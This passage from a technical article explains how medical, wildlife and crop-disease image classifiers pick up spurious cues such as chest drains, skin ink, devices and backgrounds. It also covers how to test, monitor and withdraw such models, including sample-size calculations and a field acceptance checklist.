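This method depends on a person recognising the pattern. The researchers also tried clustering the model's features automatically. Drains appeared in only 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. On a set of bone X-rays, the same technique did not separate the known subgroups.

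The newest models need the same scrutiny. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that good overall accuracy can hide very poor accuracy on a single finding. The study also takes the useful precaution of sampling the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group before comparing them. Otherwise, accuracy could differ between groups only because their patients have different diseases.

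### Paired photographs of the same lesion

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues tested whether the ink affected a classifier approved as a medical device in the European market. They ran it on images of 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without markings.

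The classifier correctly identified 84.1% of the benign moles as benign when the skin was unmarked, but 45.8% when it was marked with ink, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019) reported that the markings raised the classifier's melanoma scores. A likely reason is that doctors mark suspicious lesions more often than harmless ones, so ink appeared more often with melanoma in the training images.

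This is strong evidence because the same lesions were tested with and without ink. The classifier found 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it, so a test that counted only missed cancers would have made the ink look slightly helpful.

### Labels the picture cannot show

The finding that knee X-rays seemed to reveal beer drinking came from a deliberate demonstration with research models. The researchers analysed more than 25,000 images (Medical Economics, 2024) and also tried to predict who avoided refried beans, with accuracy that *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes as moderate. The absurd label was useful because nobody could mistake the result for a medical discovery, whereas the same accuracy in predicting something plausible, such as future arthritis, might have passed for one.

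Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the researchers' attempts to remove the cues were only marginally successful, because when one cue was removed, the networks learned another. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about the machine that made the image. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of laser light into tissue and turns the resulting ultrasound into a picture, for example of blood supply. The study used leg scans from 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease. The scans came from two machines of the same model.

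After the researchers corrected the known faults, such as broken sensors and rings of electronic noise, a research network could still identify the machine perfectly, with an area under the curve of 1.0. Given a patch of tissue 3 millimetres square, it scored 0.98 with several wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

A classifier's ability to recognise which machine took an image does no harm unless the machine also predicts the disease. G-AUDIT distinguishes these two properties as detectability and utility. The researchers therefore selected training sets in which the correlation between machine and disease ranged from −1 to 1. With no correlation, the disease classifier worked about equally well on both machines. Bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25 in either direction. If half the people are ill and each machine scans half of them all, this means one machine scans 62.5% of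 the ill people and 37.5% of the healthy people, an imbalance that could easily arise in a small study.

The two machines were different versions of the same model, one of them without European certification, so identical versions might be harder to tell apart. The researchers warn that even with a single machine, worn sensors, repairs and software updates could become cues if a study scans its patients before its healthy volunteers.

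### New camera sites

Reliance on background is easier to isolate in wildlife camera images than in hospital images, because each camera stays in one place and its background barely changes. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained research classifiers on images from ten of the sites, then tested them on images taken on other days at those sites and on images from nine new sites. The table shows the error rates for images containing an animal.

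| Images | Known sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, using the most confident picture in each burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

Cropping halved the errors, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites as at the training sites. New species can't explain this, since the sites were in one region and had a similar overall mix of animals. A crop still contains some background, along with the lighting, viewing angle and flash of a particular camera.

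A model that works at a site in June may do worse at the same site in December, because vegetation and animals change with the seasons. The researchers found that splitting the training and test data at a single date made the task harder for this reason, so they assigned alternate days to training and testing.

When a model is used in another region, the images may include species it was not trained on. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, describe accuracy falling "catastrophically" in some cases. They propose using a general detector to find animals in any region, then training a classifier on a smaller set of labelled local images.

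New sites remain difficult for later systems. Habitat-matched backgrounds, described earlier, helped only modestly on images from cameras left out of training. *WildIng* (2026) presents a model designed to be moved between regions and evaluates it on images from the African savanna and the American Southwest. The African images are single-animal crops that a detector had found with a confidence above 0.7. Scores on such crops can overstate how well a complete system would work, because animals that the detector misses never reach the classifier.

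### Starting with a silent trial

In a silent trial, the model processes a new site's images as they arrive, but nobody sees or acts on its answers. Staff diagnose patients or identify animals as usual, and the developer later compares their answers with the model's. The trial should include every machine and department that will use the model, and a wildlife project should cover more than one season.

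The developer should set the model's decision threshold before the trial, because a good area under the curve does not guarantee a workable number of alarms. Zech and colleagues chose a threshold for each test set so that the model would find at least 95% of pneumonia cases. On the Indiana test set, it found 38 of the 39 cases but also flagged about 2,900 X-rays without pneumonia, so only 1.3% of its alarms were correct.

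The images must also come from the moment when the model would be used. A trial of a collapsed-lung detector on all of a hospital's X-rays would include many taken after treatment with a chest drain, and the visible drains would inflate the score. The trial should use each patient's first X-ray, taken before anyone has inserted a drain.

### How many images to label

After release, someone has to keep checking the model against correct answers. For a random sample of *n* images and an accuracy of *p*, the 95% margin of error is roughly

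margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error for a sample of 400 images is 1.96 × √(0.16/400) = 0.039, or about 4 percentage points. A group that makes up 5% of the images will have about 20 in the sample, and its margin is 1.96 × √(0.16/20) = 0.175, or about 18 points. If the measured accuracy in that group is 80%, the true accuracy could be from about 62% to 98%. Even if the model got all 20 right, its true error rate on the group could still be as high as 14%.

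Random sampling would require labelling around 5,000 images to reach the 250 that this group needs for a margin of 5 points, so it is much cheaper to sample each group separately. Suppose the developer labels 200 images from the small group and 200 from the rest, and the model gets 60% and 81% right. Overall accuracy must then be weighted by each group's real share:

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 81% = 80%

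The overall margin widens from about 4 points to 5, but the margin for the small group is now about 7 points, which is narrow enough to detect a problem.

Records usually include the site, machine and date of each image, so developers can easily draw separate samples for them. For an unrecorded feature such as a chest drain, someone has to look at the images first. Random samples also contain few cases of a rare disease. If 1% of patients have the disease, 400 random images will contain about four cases. Sampling more of the images that the model flagged will find more cases, but the developer must also sample the images it cleared, because those include the cases it missed.

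In all these calculations, ten photographs of one deer in one burst count for little more than one.

### Why confidence and input alerts are not enough

Monitoring a model's confidence avoids the expense of labelling, but it can miss failures because a model that relies on a shortcut can be confident just because the cue is present. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models gave higher probabilities of a collapsed lung when a chest drain was visible, whether or not the lung had collapsed. The probability partly reflects the presence of a drain, so an untreated patient with a collapsed lung may get a confident "no". Crop disease classifiers can be overconfident in the same way (see "Crop disease diagnosis outside the laboratory").

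An input alert typically measures how far the features of new images are from those of the training images and gives a warning when the distance is large. It takes little effort to run and can catch obvious changes, such as a new camera or reversed colours. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that subtle changes in how a hospital takes its images can lower accuracy without setting off such alerts. An alert can also go off for a harmless change, because it measures changes in the images rather than the classifier's errors.

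A shortcut can also fail when no individual image looks unusual, which is harder to detect. A hypothetical model might find 95% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 60% of those without. If 80% of the cases have drains, as in the test set above, the model finds 88% overall. In an emergency department where only 5% have drains, it finds 62%. The training data contained plenty of X-rays without drains, so an alert that checks images one by one would find nothing unusual. An alert on the share of images with drains would work, but someone would have to suspect that drains mattered before setting it up.

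### User reports and rules for withdrawal

Users should be able to report an error in a few seconds. The report should save the image, the model's answer and version, the machine, and the answer the user thinks is correct. Someone has to read the reports together, as the radiologist did with the missed collapsed lungs, because a pattern may not be visible in any one of them. User reports can't replace labelled samples, because people notice false alarms more easily than missed cases, which may look like ordinary negative results.

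The best time to write the rules for withdrawing a model is before release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend it. Suppose the minimum accuracy for any group is 75%. If the model gets 68% of 250 images right, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the whole range is below 75% and the model should come out of use for that group. If it gets 60% of 20 images right, the range is about 39% to 81%, which is too wide to tell whether the model meets the minimum. Where a mistake could kill someone, it is safer to suspend the model until it meets the minimum on a larger set of images. If the model is counting deer, it may be reasonable to keep using it while more images are checked.

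The rules should also state who can switch the model off and what staff will do without it. A repaired model needs a new silent trial because the knee X-ray experiments showed that another cue can readily replace the first.

### What medical device rules require

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. They must report some urgent cases within five working days. Hospitals have reporting duties too. Since a 2022 change in the law, the agency can approve a plan for future changes in advance, so a manufacturer can update a model within that plan without a new application.

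The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died or there is a serious threat to public health. They may also have to report a significant rise in less serious incidents. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds monitoring duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to both laws, including later start dates for some of the AI Act's duties.

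Incident reports reveal a classifier's failure only if someone connects the harm to the device. A doctor who learns that a patient's collapsed lung went undetected may take it for an ordinary missed diagnosis. Only a count of such cases with and without chest drains would show that the classifier relies on the drains. Neither the American reporting rules nor the European regulation sets a minimum number of labelled images for each site or group, so the manufacturer and the hospital have to work out how many they need.

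## Crop disease diagnosis outside the laboratory

A farmer's photograph of a sick plant usually includes soil, stems and other leaves. But much of the research on diagnosing crop diseases has used PlantVillage, a dataset of leaf photographs. According to *A Survey of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the dataset's makers picked each leaf before photographing it on a plain sheet.

In 2016, Mohanty and colleagues took the network that had scored 99.35% on PlantVillage and tested it on two sets of pictures from elsewhere. Its accuracy was 31.40% on one and 31.69% on the other. Both are well above chance, so some of what the network had learned carried over, but a farmer would have got a wrong answer more than two times in three. Noyan's eight-pixel test suggests one reason the laboratory score was so high.

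Singh, Jain and colleagues created *PlantDoc* (2019) to provide more realistic pictures. They collected 2,598 photographs from the internet, showing 13 kinds of plant and up to 17 diseases, and spent about 300 hours labelling them. PlantDoc has become a common test for models trained on laboratory images, though it is an imperfect substitute for pictures from a farmer's phone. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) mentions significant compression artefacts in its images, and *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* notes that some show fruit or other parts of the plant. Several versions of the dataset are in use, so different papers may report results on different images.

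### Confident and usually wrong

In *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification*, Xiang, Shi and Zhu (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on the 21 PlantVillage classes that also occur in PlantDoc. It scored 99.73% on new PlantVillage images but 32.05% on 2,081 PlantDoc images, where its mean confidence was 79.76%. Guessing among 21 classes would be right about 5% of the time, so the PlantDoc accuracy is well above chance, though the researchers call it near-random.

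They then tried several standard remedies, some of which used about 200 PlantDoc images set aside for the purpose:

- *Adaptive batch normalisation.* Many networks rescale their features using averages and spreads recorded during training. This method replaces those values with ones measured on the new images.
- *Moment matching.* This shifts and stretches each feature of the laboratory images to give it the same average and spread as in the field images, then fits a new classifier. If a feature has an average of 2 and a spread of 1 in the laboratory, and 5 and 2 in the field, a laboratory value of 3 becomes 7.
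- *Domain-adversarial training.* This favours features from which a second network can't tell laboratory images from field images.
- *A different pretrained network.* DINOv2 learned its features from pictures without labels. The researchers left it unchanged and fitted only a last layer.
- *Ensembles.* These average the outputs of five models.

The last column of the table gives the error rate when the model classifies only the roughly 80% of images on which it is most confident.

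| Method | Accuracy on PlantDoc | Errors among its answers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no remedy | 32.1% | 64.3% |
| Adaptive batch normalisation | 34.3% | 62.3% |
| Moment matching | 36.6% | 59.4% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 25.2% | 71.7% |
| Five ResNet-50 networks | 31.1% | 66.2% |
| DINOv2 | 43.2% | 52.0% |
| Five DINOv2 classifiers | 43.8% | 51.7% |

The best option was still wrong more than half the time. Part of DINOv2's advantage comes from its transformer design, since another transformer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures reached 41.9%, while a ResNet-50 used in the same way, with only a new last layer, reached 28.0%.

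The researchers also tried to correct the model's confidence with *temperature scaling*, which divides the class scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. If two classes have scores that differ by 2, the leading class gets a probability of 0.88 without scaling and 0.79 with T = 1.54, the value fitted on the PlantDoc images. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Mean confidence fell to 68.6%, still more than twice the accuracy. Averaging five networks and then scaling brought confidence close to accuracy, so users would at least see that most answers were doubtful.

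Letting the model answer only above a minimum confidence did not work well either. A threshold set so that the model answered 80% of PlantVillage images let it answer only 5.1% of PlantDoc images. When the researchers chose thresholds on PlantDoc images, aiming for an error rate of 5% to 15%, the model answered about 0.3% of images and got roughly a quarter of those wrong. Confidence also did little to identify diseases missing from the training data. With a 70% minimum, the model still answered 54% of images of those diseases.

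Other models have done better on PlantDoc. *GreenAid* (Talaat, Tawfik and Shaban, 2026) lists accuracies of 48%, 60% and 68% for models trained on PlantVillage. The tests may have used different classes and versions of PlantDoc, so these figures don't reliably rank the models.

### Laboratory training and field training

Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026), in *AgriPath*, combined public datasets into a collection of 111,307 images, each marked as laboratory or field. They trained models on a more balanced subset of 28,482 images, covering 65 pairs of crop and condition. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of a class's images that the model finds:

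F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes equally, so rare diseases count as much as common ones. Random guessing scored 1.9 out of 100. SigLIP is a model similar to CLIP, and the last three models in the table write their answers as text.

| Model | Trained in laboratory: laboratory test | Trained in laboratory: field test | Trained in field: field test | Trained in field: laboratory test |
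|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.7 | 4.3 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 97.5 | 6.3 | 78.8 | 12.8 |
| SigLIP | 94.9 | 13.5 | 75.6 | 19.8 |
| CLIP | 95.8 | 11.0 | 77.0 | 17.4 |
| SmolVLM, 500 million parameters | 94.5 | 18.3 | 67.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 88.8 | 23.8 | 73.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 94.1 | 24.6 | 73.8 | 20.7 |

The vision-language models' scores fell less from the laboratory to the field than those of the two ordinary networks, but a score of 24.6 is still far too low for a farmer to rely on.

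Without training on crop diseases, CLIP scored 14.3. The larger Qwen model scored 66.9 when it chose among four answers, but 10.6 when it received the full list of classes. The models that write text sometimes gave answers outside the list, such as "icicle apple", and about 40% of their unusable answers were blank.

### Does field training carry over to laboratory images?

Mooraj and colleagues found that models trained on field images did badly on laboratory images. In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) found that training on field images transferred partially to laboratory images. The table compares the macro-F1 results of both studies with those of two others. In one of these, *A Dual-Side Synergistic LoRA Framework*, Zhang and Feng (2026) trained the larger Qwen model on CDDM, which consists mostly of field images.

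| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mooraj and colleagues, ordinary networks | Laboratory | Field | 4.3 to 6.3 |
| Mooraj and colleagues, ordinary networks | Field | Laboratory | 12.8 to 13.4 |
| Nalwanga and colleagues | PlantVillage | PlantDoc | 11.5 to 12.9 |
| Nalwanga and colleagues | PlantDoc | PlantVillage | 31.9 to 34.1 |
| Xiang and colleagues | PlantVillage | PlantDoc | 28.5 |
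| Zhang and Feng | CDDM | PlantVillage | 95.1 |

The first two studies' results are more similar than their descriptions suggest. In both, ordinary networks scored two to three times as high when trained on field images and tested on laboratory images as they did the other way round. The scores themselves differed between the studies, for several likely reasons.

One difference between laboratory and field datasets is which classes they cover. Mooraj and colleagues' laboratory images include oranges and olives, for which they had no field images, and four grape classes, of which only two appear in their field images. A model trained only on the field images can't recognise the missing classes. PlantDoc covers 13 of the 14 PlantVillage crops but also lacks some of the diseases.

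Mooraj and colleagues' field images also differ from PlantDoc's in their sources. Many come from datasets devoted to a single crop, such as apples, rice or strawberries, so a model could learn to recognise the dataset instead of the crop, which would not help it on laboratory images. PlantDoc's images come from many sources on the internet, which makes this shortcut harder to learn.

Both studies use macro-F1, but the result depends on how they count classes that don't occur in the test images. Nalwanga and colleagues report a disease score of 64.6 for corn on PlantVillage, although the same model scored 98.9 on the whole dataset. PlantVillage contains only four of the six corn classes in their benchmark. Four perfect scores and two zeros would average 66.7, so the low score probably comes from the two absent classes. The researchers instead cite it as evidence that how pictures were taken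 affects how hard they are to recognise.

Such choices can make a large difference. Xiang and colleagues also tested the move from PlantVillage to PlantDoc and got 28.5, compared with about 12 for Nalwanga and colleagues. Xiang and colleagues kept only the classes that the two datasets share, cropped the pictures to single leaves and used a larger network.

Zhang and Feng's result is harder to reconcile with the others, because Mooraj and colleagues scored only 20.7 with the same Qwen model after field training. The choice of measure can't explain a gap that large. Zhang and Feng trained on up to 50,841 images and also adjusted the model differently. About 75,000 of CDDM's 137,000 images came from visits to farms and orchards. If any of the rest resemble PlantVillage pictures, the test was easier than it seems. Zhang and Feng acknowledge that their model still needs testing on independently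 collected field images, and performance there matters more to a farmer than its score on picked leaves.

### How much of the drop comes from the background?

Moving from PlantVillage to PlantDoc changes the background, camera, light, plant varieties, disease stage, class balance and label quality. The total drop in performance therefore doesn't measure reliance on the background alone. Molhi and colleagues' background bias coefficient can't separate these causes either, since it uses only PlantVillage images.

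Part of the drop occurs because PlantDoc is a harder test. In Nalwanga and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary classifier scored 98.9 when trained and tested on PlantVillage, 57.4 when trained and tested on PlantDoc, and 11.5 when trained on PlantVillage and tested on PlantDoc. So nearly half of the 87-point drop remains even when the training and test images come from the same collection. PlantDoc has only about 2,000 training images, which accounts for some of this.

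Label errors probably account for some of it too. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026) describes removing PlantDoc images that appeared in more than one class. At least one of the labels on such an image must be wrong, unless the plant has two diseases.

Xiang and colleagues measured how the two collections differ in colour, edges and texture, and expressed each difference in units of the typical variation between classes. The largest difference was in colour saturation, at 3.90 units, followed by the density of edges near the image border, at 3.33. More edges near the border suggest a cluttered background, but saturation affects the leaf as well, so the largest difference is not specific to the background. These figures describe only the images, so they don't show which differences caused the errors.

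In the same study, accuracy was still only 32% on PlantDoc images cropped to single leaves, which removes much of the scenery. This is evidence that distant background did not cause most of the drop, though the crops still contain some background.

Xiang and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps for four pairs of laboratory and field images. In three pairs, the model misclassified the field image with high confidence, and the highlighted area had shifted from the middle of the leaf towards the background or border. This is weak evidence that the model relied on the background, because it comes from four selected pairs and the border of a tightly cropped field image may contain part of the leaf.

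Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, tested the effect of the background more directly. The study used 5,419 images from three collections, training models on one and testing them on another. The mean macro-F1 was 0.719 within a collection and 0.436 between collections, a gap of 0.283. Blacking out everything except the leaf raised the score between collections by 0.066, about a quarter of the gap.

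That estimate is uncertain. An improvement this large could have arisen by chance (p = 0.062), and a second method of finding the leaf gave a gain of only 0.040. Each pair of collections shared two or three classes, for which guessing would score about 0.44 if the classes were balanced, so the models had transferred almost nothing. The scores within a collection covered all its classes, which is a harder task, so on the shared classes alone the gap would probably have been larger and the background's share of it smaller. Two of the three collections also produced weak models, which scored 0.62 and 0.64 on test images from the same collection.

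In the rice study, adaptive batch normalisation, which helped slightly on PlantDoc, lowered the ResNet-50's score on all six transfers, by 0.119 on average. Across the three networks tested, the harm tended to be greater when the proportions of the diseases differed more between the collections. The method treats a change in the mix of diseases as if it were a change in the camera or the light. In Paul's 12 Grad-CAM maps, the model's attention to the border was slightly higher when it was right, which doesn't support the idea that errors come from focusing on the border.

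Accuracy can also fall sharply when all the images come from the field. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (Nogami, Kagiwada and Iyatomi, 2025) cites an earlier study of more than 220,000 field photographs. Macro-F1 was between 98.2 and 99.5 when the training and test images came from the same fields, and between 49.6 and 87.6 when they came from different ones. Removing the background helped only a little, which suggests that the leaves themselves carry traces of the field they grew in.

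Together, these studies suggest that the background causes part of the drop, probably less than half. None of them varied plant variety or camera separately, so it is unknown how much each contributes. A direct test of the background's effect would be to photograph the same leaf twice on the plant, once as it is and once with a plain sheet held behind it. The variety, disease and camera would then be the same in both pictures.

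### Training with pictures from the farm

Nogami and colleagues tested how much a few labelled pictures from the place of use help. They used 223,073 photographs of cucumber, tomato and eggplant leaves from 23 fields, and took the training and test images from different fields. For a few diseases this wasn't possible, so they used images from different seasons. They then added ten images per disease from the test fields to the training data and left those images out of the test.

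Their own method adds a second loss, which compares each training image with one example from every class. The similarity to class *i* is

Pᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²) / [exp(−d₁²) + … + exp(−d_c²)]

where dᵢ is the distance between the features of the image and those of the example, and c is the number of classes. If the squared distances to three classes are 1, 2 and 3, the similarities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is low when the similarity to the correct class is high. Seven times out of ten, the example comes from the new fields, so the few new images have a large influence. The table gives macro-F1.

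| Training | Cucumber | Tomato | Eggplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fields only | 47.7 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| Old and new images together | 64.9 | 72.1 | 81.9 |
| Original fields, then last layer refitted on the new images | 68.4 | 77.1 | 84.5 |
| The researchers' method | 77.2 | 78.3 | 85.2 |

Refitting the last layer gained 15.1 points on average and needed only 300 labelled images for all three crops. The more elaborate method gained another 3.6 points, mostly on cucumber, but for some tomato diseases, including late blight, it did worse than refitting. The improvement was greatest for diseases the original model almost never recognised. For bacterial spot on cucumber, refitting raised F1 from 1.7 to 77.0.

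The added images came from the fields used for testing, so the gains may not extend to other farms. The model could also learn a new shortcut from these images if, for example, all ten pictures of one disease came from the same corner of a greenhouse. The ten pictures of each disease should therefore come from different plants, places and days.

Adding a large amount of data from elsewhere is less reliable. Nalwanga and colleagues combined six datasets from the United States, Asia and Africa, and their score on PlantDoc rose from 12.9 to 39.6. But a model trained only on PlantDoc's own training images, which were also in the combined data, scored 58.1. PlantDoc made up only about 1.5% of the combined images, so it may have had too little influence on training.

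In Mooraj and colleagues' study, adding laboratory images to field images lowered the ResNet-50's score on field images from 73.2 to 69.9, but raised the larger Qwen model's from 73.8 to 78.4. Field images of each disease seem to matter more. The ResNet-50 scored 82 in the field on 12 classes with similar numbers of laboratory and field images, compared with 72 on eight classes with mostly laboratory images.

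Stronger augmentation takes little effort and is worth trying. In Paul's tests, it raised the mean score between collections by 0.070 and helped in 15 of 18 comparisons. However, the paper lists the same kinds of flips, rotations and colour changes for ordinary training, so it is unclear exactly how the stronger version differed.

Developers who combine public datasets also need to check for shared images, like the near-duplicate corn leaves described earlier. In *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification*, Canoski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) checked for exact copies between grape leaf image collections. They also warn that two datasets with the same disease label may involve different tasks, such as diagnosing a whole leaf or a single spot.

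### Trials of phone tools

A diagnostic tool can run well on a phone even when its accuracy on farms is unknown. Talaat and colleagues' GreenAid, for example, diagnoses a leaf offline in about an eighth of a second on a mid-range phone. Its reported accuracy of 98.43% was measured on PlantVillage images, and the researchers acknowledge the gap between laboratory and field as a limitation.

CABI, an international agricultural organisation, assessed Plantix, a commercial app used widely in India, in a test closer to real use in the state of Tamil Nadu. The PlantwisePlus Blog (2020) reports that the app's first diagnosis was correct in 75% of cases and that the correct one was among its top three in 80%. CABI attributed some of the misses in the other 20% to diseases that don't suit diagnosis from pictures, such as foot and collar rot in peanut. Changing the training images wouldn't fix those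 misses, because the pictures don't contain enough evidence.

The test was not entirely independent, since CABI and Plantix also worked together to improve the app's advice on 19 diseases. It is also out of date. According to GSMA's *Detecting and managing crop pests and diseases with AI*, Plantix updates its models continually and now covers nearly 800 combinations of crop and problem, up from an initial 30. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the app diagnoses diseases added since.

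PlantVillage Nuru is a free app that recognises diseases of cassava and other crops. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* describes a trial in western Kenya that examined whether using the app teaches people to recognise symptoms. In the trial, 50 farmers and 30 extension agents, who advise farmers, took a test and received training on cassava diseases. Half of the participants then used the app to inspect 100 plants over two weeks, and everyone took the test again.

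The comparison group is useful because the training alone could have raised scores. But its members did not inspect any plants for the trial, so a difference between the groups could come from practice rather than the app. A fairer comparison would ask both groups to inspect 100 plants. Such a trial measures what people learn, so a separate test is needed to measure how often the app is right.

Weed recognition carries a similar risk, with soil as the background. If one species grew mainly on dark, wet soil in the training pictures and another on pale, dry soil, a classifier could separate them by soil colour. Rain could then change its answers by darkening the soil. Testing should therefore cover each species on several soils, wet and dry, with and without straw. Testers should also score species identification separately from the much easier task of telling broad-leaved weeds from grasses.

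### What a wrong answer costs

Some errors are harmless to a grower. In one of Xiang and colleagues' examples, the model labelled a potato leaf with late blight as tomato late blight. The same organism causes both, and the grower knows which crop is in the field. An app can prevent such errors by asking for the crop first.

Other errors lead to the wrong treatment. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a fungal infection mistaken for a lack of nutrients. The grower pays for fertiliser that doesn't help while the infection spreads. Early and late blight in potatoes also need different treatments, and a classifier can confuse them. Mooraj and colleagues show a potato leaf for which CLIP gave late blight a probability of 45% and early blight 42%. If an app displayed only the first answer, the user wouldn't see that the second was almost as likely.

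A missed disease and a false alarm usually have different costs, so the more accurate tool can be the worse choice. Suppose 10 of 100 plots are diseased, an unnecessary treatment costs $20 and an untreated disease costs $300 in lost crop. A tool that labels every plot healthy would be 90% accurate but lead to $3,000 in lost crop, while one that labels every plot diseased would be 10% accurate but lead to only $1,800 in unnecessary treatment.

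| Tool | Diseased plots missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 18 | 81% | $660 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 94% | $1,240 |

Tool B is right more often, but its errors cost almost twice as much. This difference would change if treatment were expensive or harmful, or if repeated spraying made the disease resistant. A buyer should estimate these costs for each important disease before looking at any test results.

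### A short acceptance test

An extension service or other buyer can carry out a basic test in one growing season:

1. **List the problems growers actually bring.** Include healthy plants, pests, lack of nutrients and diseases the tool doesn't cover. The tool should be able to answer "I don't know".
2. **Ask growers to take the pictures.** They should use their own phones, on farms that supplied no training images. About 100 pictures of each important disease, from at least ten farms, give a margin of roughly 8 points at 80% accuracy. The margin is wider if pictures from the same farm are very alike.
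3. **Get the diagnoses independently.** A plant pathologist should examine the plant without seeing the tool's answer, and send samples to a laboratory where symptoms are ambiguous.
4. **Test the background.** Photograph 50 leaves on the plant twice as they are, and then once with a plain sheet behind them. If the answer changes much more often with the sheet than between the two ordinary pictures, the tool depends on the background.
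5. **Report each disease and farm separately.** Count missed cases and false alarms, and apply the costs estimated beforehand. Check how often the tool is right when it claims to be at least 90% confident.
6. **Compare it with current practice.** Extension agents should diagnose the same plants without the tool. A tool that is right 70% of the time may still be useful if they are right 50% of the time.
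7. **Allow one round of local training.** If the tool fails, the supplier can add ten or more labelled pictures per disease from some of the farms. The second test should use the other farms.

The contract should require the supplier to announce every change to the model, and the buyer should keep some test pictures private so it can repeat the test after each update.
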